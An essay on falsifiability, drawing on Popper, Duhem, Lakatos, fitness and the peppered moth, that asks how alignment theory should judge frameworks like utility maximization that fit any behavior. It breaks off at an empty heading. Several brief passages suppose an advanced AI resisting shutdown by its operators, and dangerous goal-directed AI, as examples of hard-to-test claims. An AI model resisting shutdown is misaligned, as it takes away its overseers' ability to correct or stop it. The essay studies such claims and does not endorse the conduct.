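# How alignment theory should judge frameworks that can fit any possible behavior

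## What it means for a framework to fit any behavior

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers often reason about such systems through general frameworks, and some of those frameworks can describe any behavior. One of them describes a system as maximizing some function. Suppose a robot's motors run off a random number generator, so that all it ever does is twitch. A function that gives one point for each twitch the robot makes, and nothing for any other movement it might have made, gives the robot a perfect score. If the robot's battery dies at noon, the function can award a point for that too. The robot therefore counts as a perfect maximizer of this function, even though it moves at random.

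Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gives the example of a twitching robot that perfectly maximizes a function rewarding exactly those twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, extends this to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximizes a function that rewards exactly what it does. Nobody would conclude that the robot wants to twitch, because it does nothing to protect its battery and has no use for a bigger motor. The function also can't help predict the next twitch, because one has to know the twitches before writing it.

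This matters because much of alignment concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. With no behavior to observe, researchers have to rely on the framework to predict it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lays out one argument of this type. Its first step is that an agent does best, whatever it cares about, by putting consistent numbers on those things and maximizing the expected total. Its second is that highly intelligent agents that pursue goals are dangerous, because their goals may not match ours. Shah objects that the twitching robot also counts as a maximizer, yet it pursues nothing. The argument needs another premise to get from "maximizes expected utility" to "pursues goals", and the framework does not supply one. The conclusion may still be true, perhaps because people will build AI systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful.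 But that is a claim about people and engineering, and it would need its own evidence.

Expected utility maximization and the free energy principle draw this kind of complaint especially often. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. An agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) defines free energy as a quantity that depends on an organism's sensory input and its internal model of what causes that input, and that sets an upper bound on how surprising the input is. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that any system that keeps its boundary can be described as minimizing this quantity.

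This worry predates alignment research. Schoemaker (1991), in *The quest for optimality*, treated utility in economics, least effort in physics, entropy in chemistry and survival of the fittest in biology as uses of one very flexible idea, optimality. He warned that in economics this flexibility encourages people to search for confirming evidence, rationalize after the fact and confuse prediction with explanation.

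### Three faults that people run together

A claim can be unfalsifiable without being a tautology, but people use "tautology", "unfalsifiable" and "untestable" as if they were the same complaint. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critical blog post, calls the principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" and correctly adds that any theorem with a computer-verified proof is one too.

A tautology, such as "a triangle has three sides", is true by the meaning of its terms, whatever the world is like. An unfalsifiable statement is compatible with every possible observation. Every tautology is therefore unfalsifiable, but not every unfalsifiable statement is a tautology. In *Utility Maximization Is an Unfalsifiable and Inadequate Explanation of Human Behavior*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson gives the example of utility maximization, which could be false even though no evidence could show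 that it is.

Hodgson argues in *Altruism and morality* (2025) that no pattern of choices can force an economist to give up the claim that people maximize utility, because nobody can observe utility. If an experimenter finds that somebody prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, the economist could suggest that the person enjoys losing or likes to see others win. If a diner prefers steak to fish one day and fish to steak on another, perhaps the steak was disappointing, or the diner saw an alarming report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson also points out that people might not be maximizing anything, even if their behavior looks consistent.

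The strength of this argument depends on what "maximizes utility" means. If it means that some quantity inside people drives their choices, Hodgson is right that the claim could be false and that choices alone cannot show that it is. If it means only that some function exists which the choices maximize, the claim is much closer to a tautology, because one can always write down such a function. Economists have held both readings. Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, whom Hodgson quotes, deny that anyone in their model is "trying" to maximize utility, while some neuro-economists have claimed that the utility function physically exists in the brain. The two readings are just as easy to confuse in alignment, where "the system maximizes a utility function" can describe either a way of representing the system's behavior or a mechanism inside it.

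There is also a dispute about whether utility maximization is unfalsifiable at all. The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that its logical form makes it so: "For all decision makers there is something they maximize." The philosopher John Watkins had earlier given a similar statement, that every metal has a melting point. If a metal has not melted yet, it may melt at a higher temperature, so no experiment settles the matter. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, replied that the economists' version is not safe in this way. Fix the options as observable bundles of goods, a, b and c. Let a consumer strictly prefer a to b, rate b at least as good as c, and rate c at least as good as a. Any utility function V for this consumer would have to satisfy

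V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

and then V(a) would be greater than itself. No such function exists, so the hypothesis is false of this consumer.

Mongin and Hodgson contradict each other less than it seems, because whether choices can refute utility maximization depends on whether someone has decided, before observing the choices, which options count as the same. In Hodgson's example, steak after the news report counts as a different option from steak before it, so the diner's choices don't refute the theory. The choices of Mongin's consumer can refute it, because option a counts as the same option throughout.

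A claim can be hard to test in practice and still rule out a great deal. In the nineteenth century, François Arago devised a way to test Newton's theory that light consists of particles, by comparing the speed of light in air with its speed in water. According to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment*, nobody could carry out Arago's procedure until Léon Foucault modified it, but the theory had ruled out some results all along. Many claims about future AI are in the same position. "An AI system that can outplan its operators will stop them from switching it off" rules out a definite outcome, but checking it requires such a system and a safe way to run the experiment.

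How to fix a framework depends on whether it is hard to test, unfalsifiable, or tautological. If a claim is merely hard to test, better instruments or more time will be enough. Neither helps with an unfalsifiable claim, which researchers have to narrow until it rules something out. A tautology needs no repair, but researchers can only add a factual claim to it and test that claim.

### Falsifiability and its degrees

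Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, though he had never seen the child. Popper could not think of any human behavior that Adler's theory or Freud's would fail to fit. He later illustrated this with two invented men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and the murderer needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the rescuer needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory explains the murderer by repression and the rescuer by sublimation. Admirers of the two theories considered this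 ability to fit every case their greatest strength, but Popper came to see it as their flaw.

Popper contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicts that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, by photographing the stars and comparing the picture with one taken of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain observations, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

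Testability therefore comes in degrees, as Popper said, though arguments over whether a theory "is falsifiable" tend to miss this. "This metal has a melting point" rules out nothing that a laboratory could observe. "It melts below 1,000 °C" rules out a fair amount, and "it melts between 80 °C and 80.5 °C" rules out nearly everything. A claim's empirical content is the set of possible observations it rules out. We can ask how much empirical content any framework has, and how much it gains with each added assumption.

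Popper did not think unfalsifiable ideas were worthless, though he is often read that way and later used the same criterion to challenge Darwinism. He expected that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed might one day become part of a testable psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus, whose sun-centered universe at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it, though later astronomers found ways to test it.

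### The Duhem problem

Foucault's experiment shows why observing something a theory forbids is seldom enough to refute it. In Newton's theory, light consists of tiny particles that matter attracts and repels at short range. Together with several further assumptions, this implies that the refractive index for light passing from air into water equals light's speed in water divided by its speed in air. That index is greater than one, so light should travel faster in water, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly.

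Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, denied that Foucault's experiment refuted the theory that light consists of projectiles. A prediction follows only from a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses, the added assumptions that connect the theory to observations, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. This is the Duhem problem. In Foucault's case, the mistake might lie in the idea that light consists of projectiles or in some assumption about how water acts on them, and the result doesn't show which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle optics that agreed with the experiment if they had wanted to.

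Scientists therefore have to choose what to give up, and no rule determines the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and proposed an eighth planet. They calculated its position and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but there was no such planet. Popper considered both guesses legitimate, because adding a planet leads to new predictions that can fail. He objected to ad hoc rescues, which save the theory but predict nothing new. Imre Lakatos later based his method of judging research programmes on that difference.

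Defenders of utility maximization can cite Duhem to argue that needing auxiliary hypotheses is not a special flaw, since Newton's mechanics also predicts nothing without them. A further test, which is not Duhem's, is whether the theory itself contributes to the predictions. Newton's laws pass this test because, without them, an eighth planet implies nothing about the orbit of Uranus. The economist Gary Becker argued that standard rationality assumptions generate testable predictions about human behavior. Hodgson objects that all of Becker's predictions depended on assumptions additional to utility maximization. That alone does not distinguish Becker's theory from Newton's, but if the added assumptions would have given the same predictions on their own, utility maximization contributed nothing to them.

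Forecasts about AI also run into Duhem's problem. A prediction that an AI system will resist shutdown assumes that training gave it goals about the future, that it understands what shutdown is, and that it is able to resist. If it doesn't resist when its operators switch it off, any of those assumptions may be the false one.

### Framework, theory and model

A framework is a general scheme for describing systems, and it yields predictions only after someone specifies the details it leaves open. A theory specifies enough of those details to make a claim about some class of things. A model applies the theory to a particular case, usually with numbers. Scientists use these words inconsistently, but the differences are real, and the principle of least action in physics illustrates them.

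For every path that a body might take between two points, one can calculate a number called the action,

S = ∫ L dt,

where L, the Lagrangian, is a function of the body's position and velocity. The principle states that the body takes the path of least action. (Strictly, the action only has to be stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path make no difference to it at first order.) As *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) explains, anyone who has a Lagrangian can then derive the laws of motion from what physicists call the Euler–Lagrange equations. For a body at height y with upward velocity v, the equation is

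d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂y.

The principle predicts nothing about any actual body until someone specifies the Lagrangian, L. As *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) puts it, the principle "does not tell you how to throw a ball". For a body of mass m near the ground, L is kinetic energy minus potential energy, L = ½mv² − mgy, where g is the strength of gravity. The equation then becomes m dv/dt = −mg, which means that the body accelerates downwards at the same rate whatever its mass. This is a theory, and a falling feather contradicts it unless one adds an auxiliary hypothesis about air. Specifying that a ball leaves the hand straight upwards at 10 meters per second gives a model, which predicts that the ball will rise about 5.1 meters. Measuring how high the ball rises could refute the model.

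Supporters of the free energy principle like this comparison. The same 2022 review calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and places it alongside least action, as a general description of things that meet a certain definition. The principle yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a specific generative model, an account of how a system's sensory input is produced. Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that enthusiasts and critics have both largely misunderstood the principle. Enthusiasts presented it as a theory of the brain or of living things, and critics complained that it made no concrete predictions. It does seem unfair to fault a framework for not being a theory. But by the same reasoning, when a theory built within a framework succeeds, much of the credit may belong to the specific assumptions added to the framework.

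*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle, but denies that least action, as physicists use it, is empty in the same way. Some possible laws of motion cannot be derived from any action. If most of nature had followed such laws, least action would have been a mathematical curiosity, and so far it does not work in some parts of physics, such as thermodynamics and systems that lose energy. Physicists who rely on it are therefore assuming something that could have turned out to be false, even before they write down a Lagrangian.

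The charge that a framework fits any behavior therefore means, fairly exactly, that for every behavior, some way of filling in the blanks yields it. Least action does not fit every behavior in this sense, but utility maximization does if nobody limits the utility function. Whether this is a fatal flaw depends on how often one may refill the blanks. Mongin takes an example from the economist Herbert Simon, the claim that y always equals k times x, with k left blank. Suppose the first observation is x = 1 and y = 2, which makes k equal to 2, and the next is x = 2 and y = 6, which makes k equal to 3. If one may pick a new k for each observation, the claim can never be refuted. If k has to stay the same, these two observations refute it, even though nobody specified k beforehand. Likewise, anyone who must choose a utility function for the twitching robot after the first hour, and keep it for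 the second, will either leave the second hour's behavior open or almost certainly predict it wrongly.

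## The dispute over whether survival of the fittest is a tautology

Long before alignment researchers complained about theories that fit everything, critics made the same complaint about natural selection, based on the phrase "the survival of the fittest". The philosopher Herbert Spencer used the phrase to sum up Charles Darwin's theory, and Darwin adopted it in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that leave the most offspring, the phrase means that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. That is a tautology, and it doesn't explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others.

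The charge of tautology came partly from biologists themselves. In 1960 C. H. Waddington defined the fittest individuals as those that leave the most offspring. He therefore called natural selection a tautology, but still considered it a powerful "weapon of explanation". J. B. S. Haldane had written in 1935 that he saw no harm in the tautology, since most mathematical theorems are tautologies too. Ronald Brady, in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged* (1979), found both remarks hard to understand. Tautologies are useful to mathematicians, who want to know what follows from their axioms, but biologists want causes. A patient who is told that impaired hearing caused his deafness learns only that he is deaf, whereas a torn eardrum would explain it.

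Biologists had a practical reason to define fitness by number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* considers an obvious alternative, close to the ordinary meaning of the word, on which one organism is fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" that its environment sets. But nobody can list all these problems, let alone add up how well an organism solves them, whereas biologists can count offspring. Counting offspring made fitness measurable, but it also made the charge of tautology harder to answer.

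### Popper's case against Darwinism

Popper took up the charge in his 1974 intellectual autobiography. Dolbeault explains in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (2024) that Popper objected only to natural selection, the mechanism Darwin proposed. Popper did not doubt that species evolved.

Popper imagined finding life on Mars that consisted of exactly three species of bacteria, genetically similar to species on Earth. He thought this would not count against Darwinism, even though the theory seems to imply that life branches into many forms. Darwinians would reply that many mutants had arisen and only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and they would give the same reply if there were one species, or none. At best the theory predicts variety under "favourable conditions", and Popper saw hardly any way to describe those conditions in general except as the ones in which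 variety appears. If one may decide whether Mars was favorable after counting its species, no count can go against the theory. The constant k in Simon's example, y = kx, caused the same problem.

Popper accepted that Darwinism makes one real prediction, that evolution is gradual, because each change comes from a small mutation. But rival theories also predict gradual change, including Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Popper also called Darwinism "almost tautological" in the way it explains adaptation. The philosopher David Hull objected that a theory either is a tautology or isn't. Dolbeault thinks Popper meant that the theory is not a tautology, but that biologists are tempted to use it as one because they have no good test of adaptation apart from survival.

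Popper concluded that Darwinism was more a "metaphysical research programme" than a scientific theory. He meant that it was very hard to test, but that it gave biologists a general idea of which problems to work on and what a good solution would look like. Many readers wrongly took the phrase as an insult. In Popper's example, nobody can deduce from natural selection which bacteria will adapt to penicillin, or when. But a biologist who accepts the theory knows to look for random genetic differences among the bacteria, and to check whether some of them let their carriers live and multiply in penicillin. Popper thought that no other theory offered this much help.

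The philosopher Michael Ruse replied in 1977 that Popper had left out the conditions that matter. If a planet had several fairly isolated habitats, genetically varied organisms and a long history of life, but no new species had ever formed there, Ruse thought at least part of modern evolutionary theory would be false. Dolbeault objects that Ruse put no numbers on his conditions, so a defender of the theory could always say that the habitats were too similar or the time too short. Dolbeault adds that most rival theories also allow species to adapt to different habitats, so the test does not single out Darwinism.

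The complaint about numbers is fair, but a test can refute a theory without singling it out. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation both imply that a dropped stone falls, and a stone that rose would count against both of them. Shared predictions make it hard to choose between rival theories, but those theories can still be refuted.

In 1978 Popper announced a "recantation", saying he had changed his mind about whether natural selection was testable. Some commentators read this as a change in Darwinism's favor, but Dolbeault argues that it changed little, because Popper had mostly just redefined natural selection. His new, narrow definition left out sexual selection, the spread of traits that help organisms win mates. Under that definition he thought the theory testable but false, because traits such as the peacock's tail show that it explains only part of evolution. Under the broad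 definition, which biologists use today, he still thought it hardly testable.

Dolbeault seems right that Popper conceded little to Darwinians. Still, Popper's narrow version of the theory shows what makes such a theory testable. It could fail because it committed its supporters in advance to one kind of explanation for everything. Admitting sexual selection weakened that commitment, but it was not an ad hoc rescue, because claims about which mates females prefer lead to new predictions that biologists can check by watching females choose.

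### Fitness as a propensity

Philosophers of biology looked for a definition of fitness that would defeat the charge of tautology. Robert Brandon proposed one in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty a similar one in 1979. Their view, called the propensity interpretation, defines fitness as a disposition to leave offspring rather than as the number of offspring actually left.

Suppose identical twins, with the same genes, live in the same place. One leaves many offspring, but lightning kills the other before it can breed. If fitness is the number of offspring, the first twin was very fit and the second had a fitness of zero. On the propensity interpretation, they were equally fit and the second was unlucky.

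Fitness, on this account, resembles solubility. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never dissolves, because solubility is a disposition to dissolve in water, which depends on how sugar and water molecules interact. Solubility can therefore help explain why a lump dissolved in a cup of tea without simply repeating that it did. An organism likewise has its fitness before it has any offspring, and that fitness depends on its physical traits and its environment. The main difference is that fitness involves chance. Sugar in hot tea dissolves practically every time, but a fitter organism only has better odds of leaving more offspring. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that x is fitter than y in a given environment if x has a more than 50% chance of leaving more offspring than y.

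Defining fitness as a propensity to leave more offspring does not remove the tautology if the outcome is also stated as a probability. According to the encyclopedia, the definition does remove it, because a propensity to leave more offspring does not guarantee more offspring. But "Organisms that will probably leave more offspring will probably leave more offspring" is as empty as the original.

The propensity interpretation shows that the empirical content lies in claims about which organisms are fitter in which environments. "Fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring" rules out nothing, but "dark moths are fitter than pale ones in sooty woods" could be false. Similarly, "soluble things dissolve in water" is close to empty, but "sugar is soluble" is a fact that somebody had to discover and that chemists can explain. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the general principle may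 be a necessary truth, but holds that it can still play a part in causal explanations.

### Finding a formula for fitness

Biologists also need fitness to be a number, so that they can compare organisms and predict how a population will change. Brandon's first proposal was the expected number of offspring,

A(O,E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ,

where each Qᵢ is a number of offspring that organism O might leave in environment E, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability that it leaves that many. An organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or four has a fitness of 2, the same as an organism that is certain to leave two.

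But two types with the same average number of offspring can fare very differently. In an example of Brandon's, type a leaves 2 offspring every year, while type b leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, so both average 2. Suppose every parent dies after breeding and all the offspring breed the following year. After ten years, a single organism of type a has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and one of type b has 1⁵ × 3⁵ = 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 512 for type a, but that is 2⁹.) Descendants multiply from year to year, so long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of the yearly numbers. For type b this is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, compared with 2 for type a.

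In 1990 Brandon added a correction:

A*(O,E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²).

Here σ² is the variance, which measures how widely the number of offspring varies, and f is "some function" of it that Brandon deliberately left open because the right one differs from case to case. For type b, the variance divided by twice the average works well. The variance is 1 and the average is 2, so the corrected fitness is 2 − ¼ = 1.75, close to the true 1.73. That function would be wrong in other cases, since selection sometimes favors more variance when average fitness is low.

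Brandon's formula is therefore a framework that leaves f unspecified, and a count of descendants can test it only if the biologist chooses f before counting. Brandon came to regard natural selection as a prescription for a research programme, whose central principle need not be testable.

Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, point to cases that a correction for variance does not cover. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all those offspring sterile. Counting grandchildren would solve this case, but in other species the sterility appears only dozens of generations later. An organism is also fitter if it has the same number of offspring earlier, other things being equal. Brandon could add a correction for each of these cases, but Pence and Ramsey doubt that an endless family of formulas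 can explain what fitness is in general.

They start instead from every possible future of an organism's line of descent:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω,t) dω ).

Each ω is one possible history of the organism's descendants, Pr(ω) is the probability of that history, and φ(ω,t) is the number of descendants at time t. The formula averages the logarithm of that number over all histories, divides by the elapsed time, and takes the limit as time goes to infinity. The exponential then converts this limit into a growth factor per generation. For type a, φ is 2ᵗ, so F = 2. For type b, φ is 3^(t/2) after any even number of years, so F = √3. The formula gives the right ranking with no correction term. It also ranks an organism that always leaves one offspring above one with an even chance of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line will almost certainly die out eventually.

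Pence and Ramsey acknowledge that their formula does not yet cover every case, because it assumes that crowding does not affect selection and that the population does not fluctuate chaotically. They cite more complicated mathematics that relaxes both assumptions. Joel Cohen and Christopher Heyde used a version of the formula for whole populations to study striped bass in the Potomac River, and it gave an accurate estimate of the bass population's average growth rate. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, also defends the propensity interpretation, but defines fitness over a specified number of generations.

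### Brady's objection

Even with a good definition of fitness, biologists need a way to tell which organisms are fitter. Suppose they estimate from past counts of offspring that the fitness of two populations is in the ratio 7 to 3, but in the next generation the two leave equal numbers. The fitter population may have had bad luck, which biologists call drift, or the estimate may have been wrong because luck had distorted the earlier counts. Checking those against still earlier counts raises the same doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists need some way to assess fitness other than counting offspring, and so returns to the design problems that most of them had given up on.

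Brady thought this practical difficulty had been the critics' real complaint. The journalist Tom Bethell had argued in *Harper's* in 1976 that biologists can tell which traits are advantageous only by seeing which animals survive. A mutation that makes a wolf faster, for example, might let it reach food before the rest of its pack, but the extra power in its legs might then strain its heart and kill it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould answered that some designs are better by an engineer's standard, regardless of which animals survive, as a shaggy coat is for a mammoth in the cold. Brady agreed that this showed Darwin's theory was not a tautology, but he thought Gould had missed the point, because biologists could not apply the engineer's standard to a whole animal. They saw that an animal had survived and then worked out why its design was good.

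Brady took an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A researcher studies birds that carry food back to their nests, and calculates which size of food would bring them the most energy for the effort. The birds prefer larger pieces, but not the size the researcher calculated. The researcher then suggests that long searches would leave the young exposed to predators, so the birds compromise. John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist, defended this way of working by saying that "the hypothesis of adaptation is not under test", only the particular model. Brady asked when it would be under test, if not then.

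This is the Duhem problem, but Brady argued that biologists are less able to deal with it than astronomers. Astronomers could calculate from Newton's laws where to look for Neptune. When a prediction about an organism fails, almost any of its traits or any feature of its surroundings might be responsible, and the theory of natural selection gives no way to calculate which. Brady concluded that natural selection had "escaped any serious testing".

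His contrast with astronomy is good, but he gave up on the birds too early when he took the suggestion about predators to be untestable. If predators cut the search short, birds whose nests are safe should search longer and come closer to the calculated size. A researcher could check this new prediction by comparing safe nests with exposed ones.

### The peppered moth

The peppered moth gives biologists a way to judge fitness without first seeing which moths survive. The species has two inherited forms, one pale and speckled, the other dark. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution and have rapidly become rarer since 1970. The usual explanation is that birds eat the moths they can see. Soot darkened the bark where moths rest by day, which hid the dark ones, and cleaner air exposed them again. Anyone can check how well a moth matches the bark without knowing whether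 it is later eaten. If this explanation is right, birds should eat a larger share of the dark moths than of the pale ones where the bark is clean.

Experiments in the 1950s supported this, but critics found faults in the methods. Experimenters had placed moths on tree trunks, where some biologists thought moths seldom rest. In many studies they had pinned up dead moths, and often they had released too many live ones in one place. Rival explanations included migration and predation by bats.

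Michael Majerus, a British geneticist, designed a larger experiment to meet these criticisms and ran it for six years in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he released one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches and let the moths settle. He kept the proportion of dark moths close to that in the local wild population. Before dawn he removed the sleeves, along with any moths resting on the netting. He counted a moth as eaten if it was gone four hours after sunrise, because these moths rarely fly by day unless disturbed. Watching through binoculars, he saw birds take about 26% of the moths that disappeared. While climbing the trees he also recorded where 135 wild moths were resting and found 35% of them on trunks, so the earlier experiments had been less unnatural than critics supposed.

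Majerus died in 2009 before publishing the results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues analyzed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Of 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21%) disappeared, compared with 100 of 342 dark moths (29%). After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was 9.1% lower than a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 15.7%. The sample of dark moths was small. In 2006, for instance, only 34 were released and 6 disappeared, a slightly smaller share than among the pale moths. But over the six years the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

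The prediction could have failed. If birds had taken both forms at the same rate, biologists would have had to doubt either the explanation or one of the experiment's assumptions, for example that missing moths had been eaten. The rival explanation, predation by bats, did fail a similar test. In separate night-time experiments, bats ate 419 moths, and Majerus found no significant difference in the rates at which they ate the two forms.

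Common sense about birds and camouflage is enough to predict that birds will eat more of the dark moths, so one might object that Darwin adds nothing. Hodgson made the same kind of objection to Becker, that all the predictions came from the added assumptions. But natural selection is needed to predict what happens to the moth population. Because moths inherit their color, a difference in survival should change the share of dark moths in later generations, and biologists can calculate by how much. Near the garden, that share fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007. Cook and colleagues estimated that selection of roughly 10 to 20% per generation was needed to explain the decline. A daily disadvantage of 9.1% adds up to about 17% over two days, and wild moths live for several. If the daily disadvantage had been a tenth of a percent, birds would still have preferred dark moths, but they could not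 have caused the decline.

This answers Brady only in part. He had already accepted the earlier moth experiments as a success for selection theory, but he considered the further claim that selection, acting on variation, produces organisms well designed for their surroundings untested. He pointed out that a gardener who pulls up dandelions also exerts selective pressure, and that one can accept this without accepting the rest of the theory. Majerus showed that biologists can sometimes predict how one trait will affect survival, but they are still far from being able to do this for a whole animal.

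### An identity, a causal claim and hypotheses that can fail

"Survival of the fittest" contains three claims, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. One is that organisms with a greater propensity to leave offspring will probably leave more. This is true by definition, so no experiment with moths could support or refute it.

Another layer is the general causal claim that inherited differences in traits make some organisms leave more offspring than others, and that over many generations this produces the adaptations we see. This could have been false, since adaptations might have come mainly from characteristics that organisms acquired during their lives and passed on, as Lamarck thought. But the claim does not specify which traits matter in which species, so a single failed prediction is seldom evidence against it. Popper and Brady found this layer hard to test.

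The last layer consists of specific selection hypotheses, such as that birds eat more dark moths than pale ones where the bark is clean. These hypotheses can fail. The hypothesis that bats caused the change in the moths failed, and so did the first model of the foraging birds.

Both sides of the dispute have unknowingly applied what is true of one layer to another. Waddington treated the causal claim as if it had the certainty of the identity, which is how he could call a tautology a weapon of explanation. Some critics concluded that the causal claim was empty because the identity is. A subtler mistake is to count the success of a specific hypothesis as evidence for the causal claim, as with the birds, but not to count a failure as evidence against it, as with the bats. Any general claim would then look well supported if its supporters tried enough hypotheses. Some failures therefore have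 to count against the causal claim, and Lakatos tried to work out which.

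## How Lakatos judged research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought that no single failure can count against a general claim such as Darwin's, but that a long record of failures explained away afterwards does. Lakatos was a Hungarian philosopher who fled to Britain in 1956 and joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics. He set out his method in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* and summarized it in a 1973 radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*.

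### Why he judged series of theories

Popper wanted scientists to specify in advance which observation would make them give up their theory. Lakatos doubted that some Newtonians could have done this any better than a Marxist could. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep it anyway.

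Lakatos used an invented story to argue that Newton's theory, taken alone, may not rule out any observation. A physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a small planet, and the planet strays from it. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Another satellite finds no field. He then either thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the problem, and he never has to give up Newton's laws.

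If even Newton's theory fails Popper's test, the test needs changing. Lakatos proposed to judge the changes that scientists make to save a theory. These changes produce a series of theories, each of which adds or replaces an auxiliary hypothesis to deal with some failure of the one before. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory keeps its predecessor's successes and also predicts some new fact. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. He thought it a mistake to call a single theory scientific or unscientific.

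Niels Bohr's theory of the atom ended with repairs of the degenerating kind. Applied to a rotating molecule of two atoms, the theory put the lines of the spectrum at multiples of a basic frequency given by

(m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1,

which yields 1, 3, 5 and so on. The observed lines did not fit. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which changes the multiples to

(m + 1)(m + 2) − m(m + 1) = 2(m + 1),

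or 2, 4, 6 and so on. This fitted, but Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc", since they had no reason for it except that it fitted. The repair happened to be correct, because wave mechanics, the theory that replaced Bohr's, implies it. So a degenerating step can be true. It just has no support beyond the failure that prompted it.

Lakatos gave two conflicting accounts of his story about the planet. In the first, none of the physicist's predictions come true. Later in the essay, he cites the story as an example of progress and claims that every prediction was eventually confirmed. The first account is more instructive. Each step in the physicist's series is theoretically progressive, because it gives astronomers something new to look for (a planet, a cloud or a field), yet the series gets nowhere, which shows that bold predictions aren't enough if their failure never counts against the theory.

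### The hard core and the protective belt

Scientists who change a theory usually keep part of it fixed. Lakatos called the fixed part the hard core, and he called a series of theories with the same hard core a research programme. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The protective belt around it consists of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the masses and positions of the planets or the way the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters change the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic. Supporters decide to follow it, and he thought they might have to reverse that decision if the programme stopped predicting new facts.

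The positive heuristic is the programme's guidance on what to work on next. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with one point-like planet moving around a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law forbids a fixed sun, because the planet pulls back, so he let both bodies move around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. No observation prompted these changes. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. If supporters change their theory only after it fails, their programme has a negative heuristic but no positive one.

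A hard core does not have to be falsifiable. Descartes's followers held that a clockwork mechanism lies behind every natural process. No observation can contradict this, because the mechanism might always be hidden. Lakatos was willing to keep such a claim as a hard core as long as the search for these mechanisms led to new predictions, some of which came true. When Descartes's followers tried to explain Newton's gravity by hidden mechanisms, they discovered nothing new, and Lakatos dismissed the result as "a mere linguistic exercise". On this view, it is acceptable for a framework to fit any behavior, but its supporters are at fault if they only use it to redescribe what others have already found.

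The definition of progress has a loophole. Someone could add "and there are black swans in Australia" to the clockwork theory, confirm that there are, and claim a successful new prediction. Lakatos knew of this problem and replied that an added hypothesis must be connected to the rest of the theory by more than the word "and", but he never specified how closely. Hodgson's complaint about Becker supplies a stricter test. The clockwork gets no credit for the swan prediction, because the prediction follows just as well without it.

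### Neptune and Vulcan

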